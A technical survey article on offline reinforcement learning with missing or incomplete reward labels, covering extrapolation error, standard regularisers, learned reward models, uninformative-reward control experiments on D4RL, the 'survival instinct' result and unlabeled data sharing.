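# Learned rewards for offline reinforcement learning when reward labels are missing or incomplete

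## Offline reinforcement learning and the missing reward

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from a fixed set of recorded data, with no further interaction with the environment. Older papers call it batch reinforcement learning. In the more familiar online kind, the learner acts, observes the result and adjusts. Such trials can be expensive in robotics and dangerous in medicine. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes records that might replace them, including patients' treatment histories, logged conversations and data from a robot's past actions.

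Most offline algorithms also assume that every recorded step has a reward, a number for how good that step was. Real records often lack rewards. Camera footage of a robot, for example, shows what the robot did but contains no rewards unless somebody has scored it. The rewards then have to come from a few annotations, human comparisons, demonstrations, written instructions, or a learned measure of distance to a goal.

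*Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) uses a simulated robot arm and four tasks, such as putting an object into a box or stacking a banana. Each task had a log of around 8,000 episodes, where an episode is one attempt of at most 400 steps. In one setting, step-by-step rewards were available for only 16 to 47 of those episodes, depending on the task. The other episodes had camera images, joint readings and motor commands, but no rewards.

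### States, rewards and values

At each step the arm is in a state $s$ (the images and joint readings), takes an action $a$ (velocities for its joints), and arrives in a next state $s'$. The reward $r$ is 1 if the task is solved and 0 otherwise. One recorded step $(s, a, r, s')$ is a transition, and the policy or mixture of policies that produced the log is the behaviour policy. In logs like these, the mixture can include scripted controllers, random motion, earlier learned policies, and people operating the arm.

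The learner should maximise the expected return, the sum of rewards with later ones discounted:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t),\qquad 0<\gamma<1 .$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that lies 100 steps ahead counts for about 0.37 now, so a quick success is worth more than a slow one. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

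$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',\,a'\sim\pi(\cdot|s')}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big].$$

To turn this equation into a training rule, an algorithm takes a transition from the log, computes the target $y = r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, and moves the network's estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards $y$. This is called bootstrapping because the target contains the network's own estimate for the next step. Value spreads backwards from the moment of success towards the start of the episode, one step at a time. It can also spread from one episode to another, which lets the algorithm combine a good approach from a failed attempt with a good grasp from a different attempt.

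In the actor-critic scheme, the Q-network is the critic and a separate policy network is the actor. Training alternates between fitting the critic to targets in which the actor supplies $a'$ and shifting the actor towards actions with high Q-values. Offline data can cause problems with both terms of the target. The reward $r$ has to come from the log, where it may be missing, and the critic has to estimate $Q(s',a')$ for an action that may not appear anywhere in the log.

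### Extrapolation error: the data lack actions

The critic trains only on recorded actions, but its training target uses its estimate for whatever action the actor now prefers. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting mistake extrapolation error and traced it to three related causes. The log may contain nothing similar to the preferred action. Its finite sample of next states may not reflect the environment's true transition probabilities. Training also weights each transition by its frequency in the log, which can differ substantially from its frequency under the new policy. The errors need not be overestimates, but the actor's update favours actions with high estimated values, so it selects overestimated ones, and bootstrapping then passes the overestimates back to earlier states. An online learner would try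 the overrated action, get a poor result and correct the estimate, but an offline learner cannot collect the new data needed for that correction.

Fujimoto and his co-authors showed the effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm. They trained an offline agent on three kinds of log: the full training history of another agent with heavy exploration noise, a million transitions from a trained expert, and a buffer that two agents shared while only one of them acted. In all three cases, the offline agent did markedly worse than the agent that had collected the data. The shared buffer is the strongest evidence, because both agents ran the same algorithm on identical data and the offline agent still did worse in every trial. With expert data, the offline agent soon drifted to actions the expert had never taken, and its value estimates diverged.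 All these logs included the true reward at every step, so missing labels cannot explain the failure.

### Incomplete reward information: the data lack labels

Conversely, the arm's log may record every action of an excellent insertion but no value for $r$. The critic then has no target to train on, however well the log covers the actions.

Reward labels can be incomplete in several ways, and in the most extreme case the log contains no rewards at all. According to *Mind the Gap* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023), researchers typically turn to imitation when rewards are missing or wholly wrong. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning to train the policy to reproduce recorded actions. It needs no rewards, but it copies poor attempts along with good ones unless someone has separated them. Even when the recorded actions are optimal, small errors can compound, because one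 wrong move can take the policy into states unlike any in its training data. Levine and colleagues give a worst-case bound on mistakes that grows as $H^2\epsilon$ for an episode of $H$ steps and an error rate of $\epsilon$. For 400 steps and one error in a thousand, that term is 160 mistakes. If the learner could collect new states and have them labelled with the right action, the corresponding term would be $H\epsilon$, or 0.4.

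Other logs have reward labels for a few steps, as in the arm example. These labels are precise but laborious to produce. Labelling only whether each episode succeeded takes less work. A successful demonstration must contain at least one step that deserves a reward, but that step isn't marked. Konyushkova and colleagues used between 181 and 371 such episodes per task.

Sparse goal rewards are a less clear-cut case of missing reward, because every step has a reward value but most of the values are zero. A goal-conditioned policy takes a target state as input and tries to reach it. Its training data can come from hindsight relabelling, which treats a state the episode later reached as though it had been the goal. Nobody has to write a reward by hand, but the policy is rewarded only when it reaches the goal. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Policies Offline with Self-Supervised Reward Shaping* (Mezghani,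 Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2023) reports that methods of this type fail at long-horizon tasks. The arm's ground-truth reward (the task's real reward, which experimenters hide from the learner and use to score the result) is sparse in the same sense, yet Konyushkova and colleagues used offline training on it as the upper bound for their other methods. Sparseness is therefore a matter of degree, and it hurts learning when bootstrapping has to carry a rare signal back over many steps.

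Finally, the annotator may be able to compare moments without being able to assign each one a reward value. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, had people draw a curve over a recorded episode, higher where things were going better. The absolute heights mean little, so training relies on their ranking. Li and colleagues add the case where every row of the log has a reward but the rewards are misleading, for example because they are only partially correct or were carried over from another task.

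A log has poor coverage when it lacks the states and actions a good policy needs, which is a separate problem from either gap. If no episode comes near a successful insertion, it may be impossible to discover one, whatever the labels. Levine and colleagues argue that an offline algorithm can do nothing about poor coverage, so they set the problem aside and assume coverage is adequate.

### The standard regularisers

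The usual remedies for extrapolation error keep the learned policy close to the recorded actions. Actor regularisation adds an extra term or a weighting to the policy update. Critic regularisation changes value learning so that actions outside the data receive lower values or are never used in the targets. Both are forms of pessimism, which means using low value estimates where data are scarce.

TD3+BC is the plainest actor regulariser. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took TD3, an existing online actor-critic algorithm, and added a behaviour-cloning term to its policy update:

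$$\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^2\Big],\qquad \lambda=\frac{\alpha}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}|Q(s_i,a_i)|}.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset. The Q term pulls the policy towards actions with high estimated value, and the squared term pulls it back towards the actions in the dataset. Fujimoto and Gu set $\alpha = 2.5$. Because $Q$ grows with the scale of the reward and the squared distance does not, the Q term is divided by the average size of $Q$. Doubling every reward then leaves the balance between the two terms unchanged, which helps with learned rewards because their scale is often arbitrary. Across 15 locomotion datasets from the D4RL benchmark, TD3+BC reached a total score of 979, against 764 for conservative Q-learning and 595 for behaviour cloning. It trained in 39 minutes, while conservative Q-learning took over four hours.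 Fujimoto and Gu note that the released code for conservative Q-learning scores below its published results. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still presents TD3+BC as a simple and strong baseline.

Critic-regularised regression (CRR) also acts on the actor, despite its name. Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Critic Regularized Regression*, optimise

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(s,a)\,\log\pi(a|s)\big],\qquad f=\mathbb{1}\big[\hat{A}(s,a)>0\big]\ \ \text{or}\ \ f=\exp\!\big(\hat{A}(s,a)/\beta\big),$$

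where the advantage $\hat{A}(s,a)$ is $Q(s,a)$ minus the average Q-value of a few actions sampled from the current policy. This is behaviour cloning on a filtered or reweighted log: the policy copies recorded actions, and copies most strongly those that the critic rates above its own present choices. With $f=1$ everywhere it is plain cloning.

The critic helps distinguish good actions from lucky ones. Wang and colleagues describe two levers, one giving a reward of 0 or 1 with equal chance and the other always giving 0.9, and a log in which two thirds of the pulls are on the first. A method that weights actions by their observed rewards will favour the first lever because the log contains many lucky pulls of it. An accurate critic estimates the levers' values at 0.5 and 0.9, so the filter keeps only pulls of the second.

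Conservative Q-learning (CQL) regularises the critic. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the ordinary squared error against the target $y$:

$$\min_{Q}\ \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\mu(\cdot|s)}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

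The distribution $\mu$ selects actions to which the critic currently assigns high values, so the penalty lowers those values and raises the values of recorded actions. When $\mu$ is the policy under evaluation and $\alpha$ is large enough, the policy's estimated value at each recorded state is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. This guarantee covers the average over the policy's actions, so individual Q-values may still be too high. The penalty also tends to make the critic underrate good policies. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) replaces the one-step target with a multi-step one, partly to reduce this over-pessimism.

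Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids the question by learning from recorded actions only. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, introduce a state-value network $V(s)$ and two losses:

$$L_V=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,|\tau-\mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2\,\big],\quad u=Q(s,a)-V(s),$$

$$L_Q=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a))^2\big].$$

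With $\tau$ above one half, the loss $L_V$ penalises $V$ more for falling below a recorded action's value than for exceeding it, so $V$ settles near the values of the better recorded actions. Suppose the log holds three actions at one state, worth 0, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.33, while the minimiser of $L_V$ is 0.54 at $\tau=0.7$, which *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) gives as the typical setting, and 0.82 at $\tau=0.9$. As $\tau$ approaches 1, the minimiser approaches the value of the best recorded action, and the critic never evaluates an action outside the data. Keeping $V$ separate lets $L_Q$ average over chance outcomes, so a lucky transition is not mistaken for a good action.

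The policy then maximises $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\exp(\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s)))\log\pi(a|s)]$, much as in CRR, except that $\beta$ multiplies the advantage $Q(s,a)-V(s)$ instead of dividing it. Kostrikov and colleagues print this objective as a loss but omit the minus sign needed for minimisation; *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) includes it.

All four methods require the reward $r$. IQL uses it in the loss $L_Q$, CQL uses it in the target $y$, and TD3+BC and CRR rely on a critic trained on it. A regulariser therefore cannot make up for missing reward labels.

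### Where the contrast comes from

The practice of contrasting learned rewards with actor and critic regularisation can be traced to the related-work section of Zhang and Tan's *Adaptive Reward Shifting Based on Behavior Proximity for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (IJCAI 2023). They first sort offline methods by whether these regularise the actor or the critic, then present reward engineering as something researchers do "instead of" either. They divide reward engineering into two kinds. Some work learns a supplementary reward because reward information is incomplete, for which they cite Mezghani et al., Konyushkova et al. and Cabi et al. Other work modifies a complete reward to curb extrapolation error, for instance by subtracting a penalty where a learned model of the environment is uncertain. Zhang and Tan's own method belongs to the second kind, since it raises rewards for recorded actions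 and lowers them for others.

Modified rewards can be described as a replacement for a regulariser, since they do the same job in a different way. That description fits learned rewards poorly because Konyushkova and colleagues, for example, trained their policies on the predicted rewards with critic-regularised regression (CRR).

### Label first, then learn

Konyushkova and colleagues set out their procedure in three steps, and much of the work on missing rewards follows the same pattern:

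1. Obtain a reward function $R$ from whatever supervision exists, such as a few labelled episodes or a set of demonstrations.
2. Run $R$ over the whole dataset and attach the prediction $\hat{r}_t = R(s_t)$ to every recorded step.
3. Train a policy on the labelled dataset with an offline algorithm.

When $R$ is a trained network, it is called a reward model. In the arm experiments, half of the episodes were available for training it. To guard against overfitting, the policy's data also included episodes not used to train the reward model. The reward model can also be trained alongside the policy, as in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020), which again uses CRR as the offline algorithm.

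When rewards are labelled separately from policy learning, a single log can serve many tasks and the offline algorithm can stay unchanged. Cabi and colleagues relabelled all their stored robot data, most of it a by-product of other tasks, with predicted rewards for a new task. In *Improving Offline RL by Blending Heuristics*, Geng, Pacchiano and colleagues (2023) modified the rewards and discount factors in data that already had rewards, then ran four existing algorithms on it, including CQL, TD3+BC and IQL. This improved performance by 9% on average over 27 datasets.

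The weak point is that the critic uses predicted rewards exactly as it would use real ones. If $R$ is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ at each step, the value of a fixed policy can be off by up to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\,\epsilon$ at $\gamma=0.99$. The regularisers offer little protection against this. Suppose the reward model gives a banana held just above the stack the reward for a finished job. The action that brought it there is in the data, so TD3+BC and CRR will let the policy copy it, CQL will not single it out for a lower value, and IQL will treat it as one of the best actions in the data.

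## Checking whether a dataset needs a learned reward

A reward model takes effort to build and can mislead the critic, so it makes sense to check first whether the dataset needs one. Several popular benchmarks don't need one, because offline algorithms score about the same on them with every reward set to zero as with the true rewards.

### Training on rewards that carry no information

The test keeps the transitions and the algorithm fixed and changes only the rewards. One run uses the learned reward. Control runs use zero for every transition, a constant such as the dataset's average reward, a random number for each transition and, if the true reward is available, its negative. Runs with the true reward and with behaviour cloning give reference points. The experimenter then scores the resulting policies with the true reward or has a person watch real trials. The reward model cannot be used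 for scoring, since a policy may score highly on it by exploiting its errors.

A good score with a learned reward shows that the reward model is useful only if control runs with uninformative rewards score worse. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) fitted reward models to comparisons between recorded clips. On hopper-medium, a dataset recorded from a partly trained one-legged robot, their best model led to a score of 93.6, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and training on the true reward gets 100. Converted to that scale, their raw scores are about 104 for a constant reward and 83 for zero rewards, so the 93.6 doesn't show that the model learned anything useful. On maze2d-medium, where a ball has to reach a fixed target, their best model led to 86.4 while both uninformative rewards scored below 0, so there the score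 does show that the model learned something useful.

The controls differ in what they test. Zero and constant rewards are equivalent only if all episodes last equally long. If the constant is $c$ and an episode has $T$ steps left, the remaining return is

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a constant reward of $c=1$ and a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted return is 9.6 for 10 remaining steps and 63 for 100. A positive constant therefore favours long episodes, which suits a robot whose episode ends when it falls, while a negative constant favours short ones, which suits a task that ends on success. Random rewards between 0 and 1 act like a constant of 0.5 with noise added. Negated rewards are the harshest control, because if a policy still does well when trained with them, its score depends very little on the reward.

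Zero rewards can produce a competent policy because they turn several offline algorithms into behaviour cloning. Shin et al. show this for advantage-weighted regression (AWR), a relative of CRR that weights each recorded action by $\exp((R_{s,a}-V(s))/\beta)$, where $R_{s,a}$ is the return that followed the action in the log. If all rewards are zero, then $R_{s,a}$ and $V(s)$ are zero too, so every weight is 1 and AWR becomes plain cloning. The exponential version of CRR and the policy step of IQL reduce to cloning in the same way once their critics have settled at zero. But the other version of CRR copies only actions with an advantage above zero, so with an exact critic it would copy none. TD3+BC divides by the average size of $Q$, which magnifies any small errors in a critic that should output zero.

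### An audit of the D4RL benchmark

Shin and colleagues ran the zero and constant controls on 17 datasets from D4RL, the benchmark on which researchers most often compare offline algorithms. They used AWR, CQL and two older methods, BCQ and BEAR, which keep the policy close to the recorded actions. These are some of the AWR scores, in each task's own units:

| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
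|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| maze2d-medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| flow-merge-random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 |
| halfcheetah-random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 |
| kitchen-complete | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 4096.0 | 3984.4 | 3898.3 | −285.8 |
| hopper-medium | 1152.1 | 1192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| hopper-expert | 571.7 | 617.2 | 427.6 | 18.3 |

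To decide which datasets could test reward learning, they divided the gap between the true-reward score and the best score in the other three columns by the gap between the true-reward score and the worst. They set the threshold at 20% and kept the first five datasets in the table: two mazes, a traffic-merging task, a simulated running robot with random data, and a robot arm in a kitchen.

The evidence for these five datasets is uneven. Halfcheetah-random is exactly at the threshold, and the printed scores for kitchen-complete with true and zero rewards are identical to one decimal place. The evidence is stronger for the mazes and the traffic task. On maze2d-medium, CQL scored 107.9 with the true reward and 34.3 with the better of the two uninformative rewards. On the traffic task, it scored 156.1 and 98.1, respectively.

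A dataset can distinguish good rewards from bad only if the algorithm learns the task with the true reward. BEAR did not learn the task on maze2d-medium, where it scored 18.6 with the true reward and 29.8 with the average reward, both below a random policy. The same problem weakens some of the AWR results on expert data. AWR reached only 468 on halfcheetah-expert with the true reward, so there was little performance for zero rewards to reduce. BEAR gives a better test on that dataset, scoring 11,329 with the true reward and 10,628 with zero rewards.

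Shin and colleagues conclude that datasets of purely expert behaviour need no reward learning, since copying the data already gives a policy close to the best available. Rewards matter when the data is random or comes from many tasks. In the maze data, the ball travels between randomly chosen places, so cloning reproduces the wandering, and only the reward identifies the target.

### Doing better than the data with the wrong reward

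Cloning cannot explain every case, because some policies trained on useless rewards do far better than the data. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using four reward labelings: the original reward, zero, a random number between 0 and 1, and the negated reward. They trained about 16,000 agents, mostly on 15 D4RL locomotion datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark.

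The five algorithms tested were IQL, CQL, ATAC, PSPI and the decision transformer. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, and they train the critic to give the current policy as low a value as the data allow. The decision transformer predicts actions from a desired return and does not explicitly maximise returns. Its scores hardly varied with the reward labels.

The table gives scores for three datasets on D4RL's scale, which is roughly 0 for a random policy and 100 for an expert. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" data come from many stages of its training, and "medium-expert" data come from both a partly trained policy and an expert. Behaviour cloning scored 53.3 on medium, 26.7 on medium-replay and 67.9 on medium-expert.

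| Dataset | Algorithm | True | Zero | Random | Negated | True, falls deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 88.1 |
| | IQL | 57.4 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 | 43.0 |
| | CQL | 85.0 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 | 46.3 |
| hopper-medium-replay | ATAC | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 | 99.4 |
| | IQL | 61.0 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| | CQL | 79.7 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
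| halfcheetah-medium-expert | ATAC | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 | – |
| | IQL | 94.8 | 56.5 | 70.8 | 37.9 | – |
| | CQL | 75.2 | 81.2 | 69.6 | 42.4 | – |

On hopper-medium, ATAC did better with every wrong reward than with the true one. The robot in the data fell after 457 steps on average. ATAC's policies kept it upright for nearly the full 1,000 steps, although none of the wrong rewards was designed to encourage that.

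The last column is needed to interpret the others because, for hopper and a two-legged walker, Li and her co-authors deleted the transitions in which the robot falls before training on wrong rewards, but the "True" column uses the full data. Deleting the falls changes the scores a lot by itself. On a log of random hopper motion, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward, 18.8 with the true reward and no falls, and 22.6 with zero rewards, so most of the apparent gain from zero rewards comes from the deletion. On hopper-medium-replay, IQL and CQL collapsed with wrong rewards, but they also collapsed with the true reward after the falls were deleted, so the collapse can't be attributed to wrong labels. The halfcheetah rows give a cleaner comparison for these two algorithms because the halfcheetah never falls and its episodes all have the same length.

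The tuning also makes the wrong rewards look more effective than they are. For every algorithm except the decision transformer, the experimenters used the true score to choose one or two settings separately for each dataset and labeling. Someone whose log has no rewards could not tune this way.

### The survival instinct

A small grid world shows how a wrong reward can lead to the right behaviour. The agent should reach a key, worth +1, and avoid lava, worth −1. Recorded episodes end early if the agent touches the lava and otherwise run to the time limit. The agent can stay at the key forever. Li and colleagues trained a tabular algorithm called PEVI, which starts from pessimistic values and subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times action $a$ was taken in state $s$ in the data.

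With zero, random or negated rewards, PEVI learned the same policy, which reached the key. Behaviour cloning failed to reach it. Episodes that were cut short lead to states with no data. PEVI assumes the worst possible value for those states, so it favours paths along which the data continue, and these happen to end at the key. This preference for staying inside the data in the long run is called a survival instinct. Behaviour cloning lacks it because it copies actions that are common in the data, even when they lead to states where the data stop.

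In general, if $\tilde r$ is the reward in the dataset, right or wrong, and $\mu$ is the distribution of recorded state-action pairs, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r}(d_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^\pi_{c_\mu}(d_0)\le 0,\qquad c_\mu(s,a)=\mathbb{1}[\mu(s,a)=0].$$

Here $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and $V^\pi_{c_\mu}(d_0)$ is the expected discounted number of steps outside the data. Pessimism imposes the constraint implicitly, because assigning a low value to everything outside the data acts as a large penalty for going there.

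Staying inside the data helps only if the policies that stay inside are good ones. The paper calls such data positively biased. For a set $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ of possible labelings, the data distribution is $\tfrac1\epsilon$-positively biased if

$$\max_{\tilde r\in\tilde{\mathcal R}}\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\tilde r}(\delta)}\ \big[V_r^{\pi^*}(d_0)-V_r^{\pi}(d_0)\big]\le \epsilon+O(\delta)\quad\text{for all }\delta\ge 0,$$

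where $r$ is the true reward, $\pi^*$ is the best policy for it, and $\Pi_{\tilde r}(\delta)$ contains every policy that solves the constrained problem to within $\delta$. In words, take the worst labeling in the set and the worst policy that nearly solves the constrained problem for it. If that policy still loses no more than about $\epsilon$ of true return, the data do most of the work that the reward would otherwise do.

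Data from an optimal policy have infinite positive bias for any reward, because a policy that stays within the data must act optimally. Mediocre data can also have positive bias if the longer episodes are the better ones. The paper calls this length bias, and it arises when someone stops recording as soon as things go wrong or when the simulator ends an episode at a fall. An expert who occasionally takes terrible actions can be a good model for cloning and still produce data with no positive bias, because the data include those actions.

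The main theorem puts the pieces together. Its conditions are:

- The data cover every state and action that an optimal policy visits.
- The labels lie between −1 and 1, and the data are $\tfrac1\epsilon$-positively biased for the set of labelings.
- The constrained problem has a solution that the data cover, and allowing slightly more time outside the data does not make the achievable labelled return jump.
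- The algorithm is pessimistic enough. Its policy must do nearly as well as any covered policy under every reward that agrees with the labels on the data and may be very low elsewhere.

Then, with high probability, the learned policy's true return is within $\epsilon+O(\iota)$ of the best possible, and its discounted probability of having left the data is at most $\iota$. The error $\iota$ shrinks as pessimism and the amount of data increase. Li and colleagues call offline learning doubly robust because it can succeed if the reward is correct or if the data are positively biased. They prove the pessimism condition for ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms, but not for IQL or CQL, so the theorem is at most a suggestive explanation for those two. The analysis also does not account for how hard it is to find a surviving policy by optimisation.

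In a separate experiment based on the safety half of the theorem, the authors kept the true rewards, deleted every transition with a safety cost from 16 safety benchmark datasets, and ran ATAC on the rest. The resulting policies stayed within the cost limit on 9 datasets, while the best specialised safe algorithm for each dataset did so on 7. Both did poorly on most tasks that involve driving in circles.

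In the Meta-World experiments, each dataset held 10 episodes from a scripted controller and 100 from the same controller with noise added. On inserting a peg, behaviour cloning succeeded in 58% of trials, while ATAC succeeded in 82% with the true reward and 92% with the negated reward. On picking an object from a bin, cloning succeeded in 72% of trials and ATAC in 41% with the true reward. However, these datasets contain information about success even without the true reward. Episodes were marked as finished when they reached the goal, so the algorithm treats success as something that can last forever. This marker is close to a success label, and somebody has to supply it. In the original version of the benchmark, successful and failed episodes all last 500 steps, and the paper notes that its data have no positive bias in general.

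### When wrong rewards stop working

Broad data make offline learning less robust to a wrong reward, because they contain many ways to survive. On hopper-medium-replay, ATAC scored 22 to 51 points lower with a wrong reward than with the true reward (with falls deleted). Halfcheetah data have no length bias, and in the medium-expert mixture a mediocre run stays inside the data just as well as an expert one. Without a good reward, collecting more varied data can make the result worse, although it is usually good advice in offline learning.

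Li and colleagues propose a rough measure of how much a dataset does on its own:

$$\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negated}}),\,0\}},$$

where $\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible score and the other terms are true scores after training on each wrong reward. If 100 is the best score, ATAC's results give about 12 for hopper-medium and 1.7 for halfcheetah-medium-expert. The second dataset plainly needs a reward.

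Data can also be biased against the user's aim. Suppose the people operating a robot arm stop recording as soon as the banana is on the stack, but let failed attempts run for all 400 steps. The long episodes are then all failures, and unless the operators mark success as a lasting state, a pessimistic algorithm will favour hovering near the stack over stacking the banana. Li and colleagues warn that with such data even the right reward may not produce the right behaviour. They raise the same concern about social prejudice in recorded decisions, which new reward labels may not easily correct.

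### Zero rewards for the unlabelled part of a log

*How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tests a simpler method than a reward model for logs with rewards on only some transitions. The method, unlabeled data sharing (UDS), keeps the known rewards and gives every other transition the lowest possible reward, set to zero. If the true reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, these added labels are wrong only for successful steps.

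Counting missing rewards as zero causes errors that depend on how the labels are spread. Let $f(s,a)$ be the fraction of an action's samples that have a label. Its average reward in the combined data is then $f(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. Suppose action A has a true reward of 1, with 10 labelled and 30 unlabelled samples, so its average is $10/40=0.25$. Action B has a true reward of 0.4 and 10 samples, all labelled, so its average stays at 0.4. B now looks better than A, as it would whenever A had more than 15 unlabelled samples. If B also had 30 unlabelled samples, its average would fall to 0.1 and A would stay ahead, so an even spread of missing labels preserves the ranking.

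Yu and his co-authors derive a lower bound on the return of the learned policy. It starts from the return of the policy that generated the combined data, adds a term for the improvement that offline learning makes, and subtracts two errors. One is the reward bias,

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(d^{\beta}(s,a)-d^{\pi}(s,a)\big)\,\big(1-f(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a),$$

where $d^\beta$ and $d^\pi$ are the frequencies of each state-action pair in the combined data and under the learned policy. In the example, with a single step and no future, 80% of the data are A and the learned policy always picks B. The bias is $0.8\times0.75\times1=0.6$ for A and nothing for B. By the zero-filled labels, switching to B raises the average reward from 0.28 to 0.40. In truth it lowers the average from 0.88 to 0.40. The apparent gain of 0.12 minus the bias of 0.60 gives exactly that loss of 0.48.

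The other error comes from having too few samples. It shrinks as unlabelled data add samples, but grows as the learned policy departs from the behaviour in the data (distribution shift). It also grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, while the reward bias grows only with $1/(1-\gamma)$. UDS should therefore help most when the task is long, the labelled set is small and the unlabelled set is large. Low-quality unlabelled data add little reward bias, because their true rewards were low anyway.

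Reweighting the unlabelled data can reduce the bias. Keeping only 10 of A's unlabelled samples raises its average to 0.5 and restores the correct order. The paper finds that, considering only the bias, the ideal data would contain each state-action pair in proportion to $\sqrt{d_L(s,a)\,d^\pi(s,a)}$, where $d_L$ is the pair's frequency in the labelled data and $d^\pi$ is its frequency under the policy $\pi$. Those frequencies are hard to estimate offline, so the practical version borrows a rule called conservative data sharing, which keeps an unlabelled transition only if its conservative Q-value exceeds a chosen percentile of the Q-values in the labelled data.

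Yu and colleagues compared both versions against a reward model and against true rewards for all the data. The hopper and ant experiments used 10,000 labelled expert transitions. The ant is a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The Meta-World row shows the average success rate (%) across four tasks with doors and drawers.

| Task and unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Reward model | UDS | Reweighted UDS | True rewards |
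|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper, random | 77.1 | 67.6 | 78.6 | 81.5 | 86.1 |
| hopper, medium | 77.1 | 51.7 | 64.4 | 78.3 | 64.6 |
| ant, medium maze | 17.2 | 0.0 | 82.7 | 82.6 | 83.1 |
| ant, large maze | 0.7 | 0.0 | 33.1 | 47.1 | 50.2 |
| Meta-World, other tasks | 33.4 | 41.0 | 56.4 | 71.2 | 59.4 |

In the second row, UDS did worse than using the labelled data alone, but so did using the true rewards. The mediocre data, rather than the zero labels, caused almost all of that drop. Reweighting helped because it left out much of the mediocre data.

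In the Meta-World experiment, about 60% of the data from other tasks already succeeded at the target task, so many of the zero labels were false. Oddly, more false labels went with better policies. The average success rate of UDS fell to 21% when the experimenters filtered those data so that only 5% succeeded, and it was 57% when 90% succeeded. This is because the data wrongly labelled zero also showed how to do the task. The result fits the survival-instinct results, in which the behaviour in the data can matter more than the reward.

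UDS fails when the extra data add neither good behaviour nor needed coverage. With 10,000 labelled medium transitions and a million unlabelled random ones, UDS lowered hopper's score from 28.7 to 9.9, and reweighting raised it to 33.2. The amount of unlabelled data matters too. With 10,000 labelled random transitions, UDS scored 97.0 after adding a million unlabelled expert transitions, close to the 102.8 with true rewards. With only 10,000 expert transitions added, it scored 10.0, compared with 71.9 with true rewards, and reweighting did not help.

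Yu and colleagues suggest why using a reward model can work worse than labeling missing rewards as zero. Zero labels never overstate a reward, but a model can overestimate or underestimate it, and policy learning favors actions whose rewards are overestimated. Pessimistic reward models, which predict low rewards where labels are scarce, are meant to avoid this problem while still using the model's predictions.

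Their reward models were also trained on very little labelled data. On hopper with medium unlabelled data, doubling the labelled expert transitions to 20,000 raised the reward model's score from 51.7 to 96.7, close to the 99.2 for UDS. On Meta-World's door-closing task, training with the reward model gave a 99% success rate, compared with 12% for UDS. The control runs for a partly labelled log should therefore include UDS and training on the labelled part alone, and the reward model has to beat both.

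## Learning a reward from a few annotated episodes

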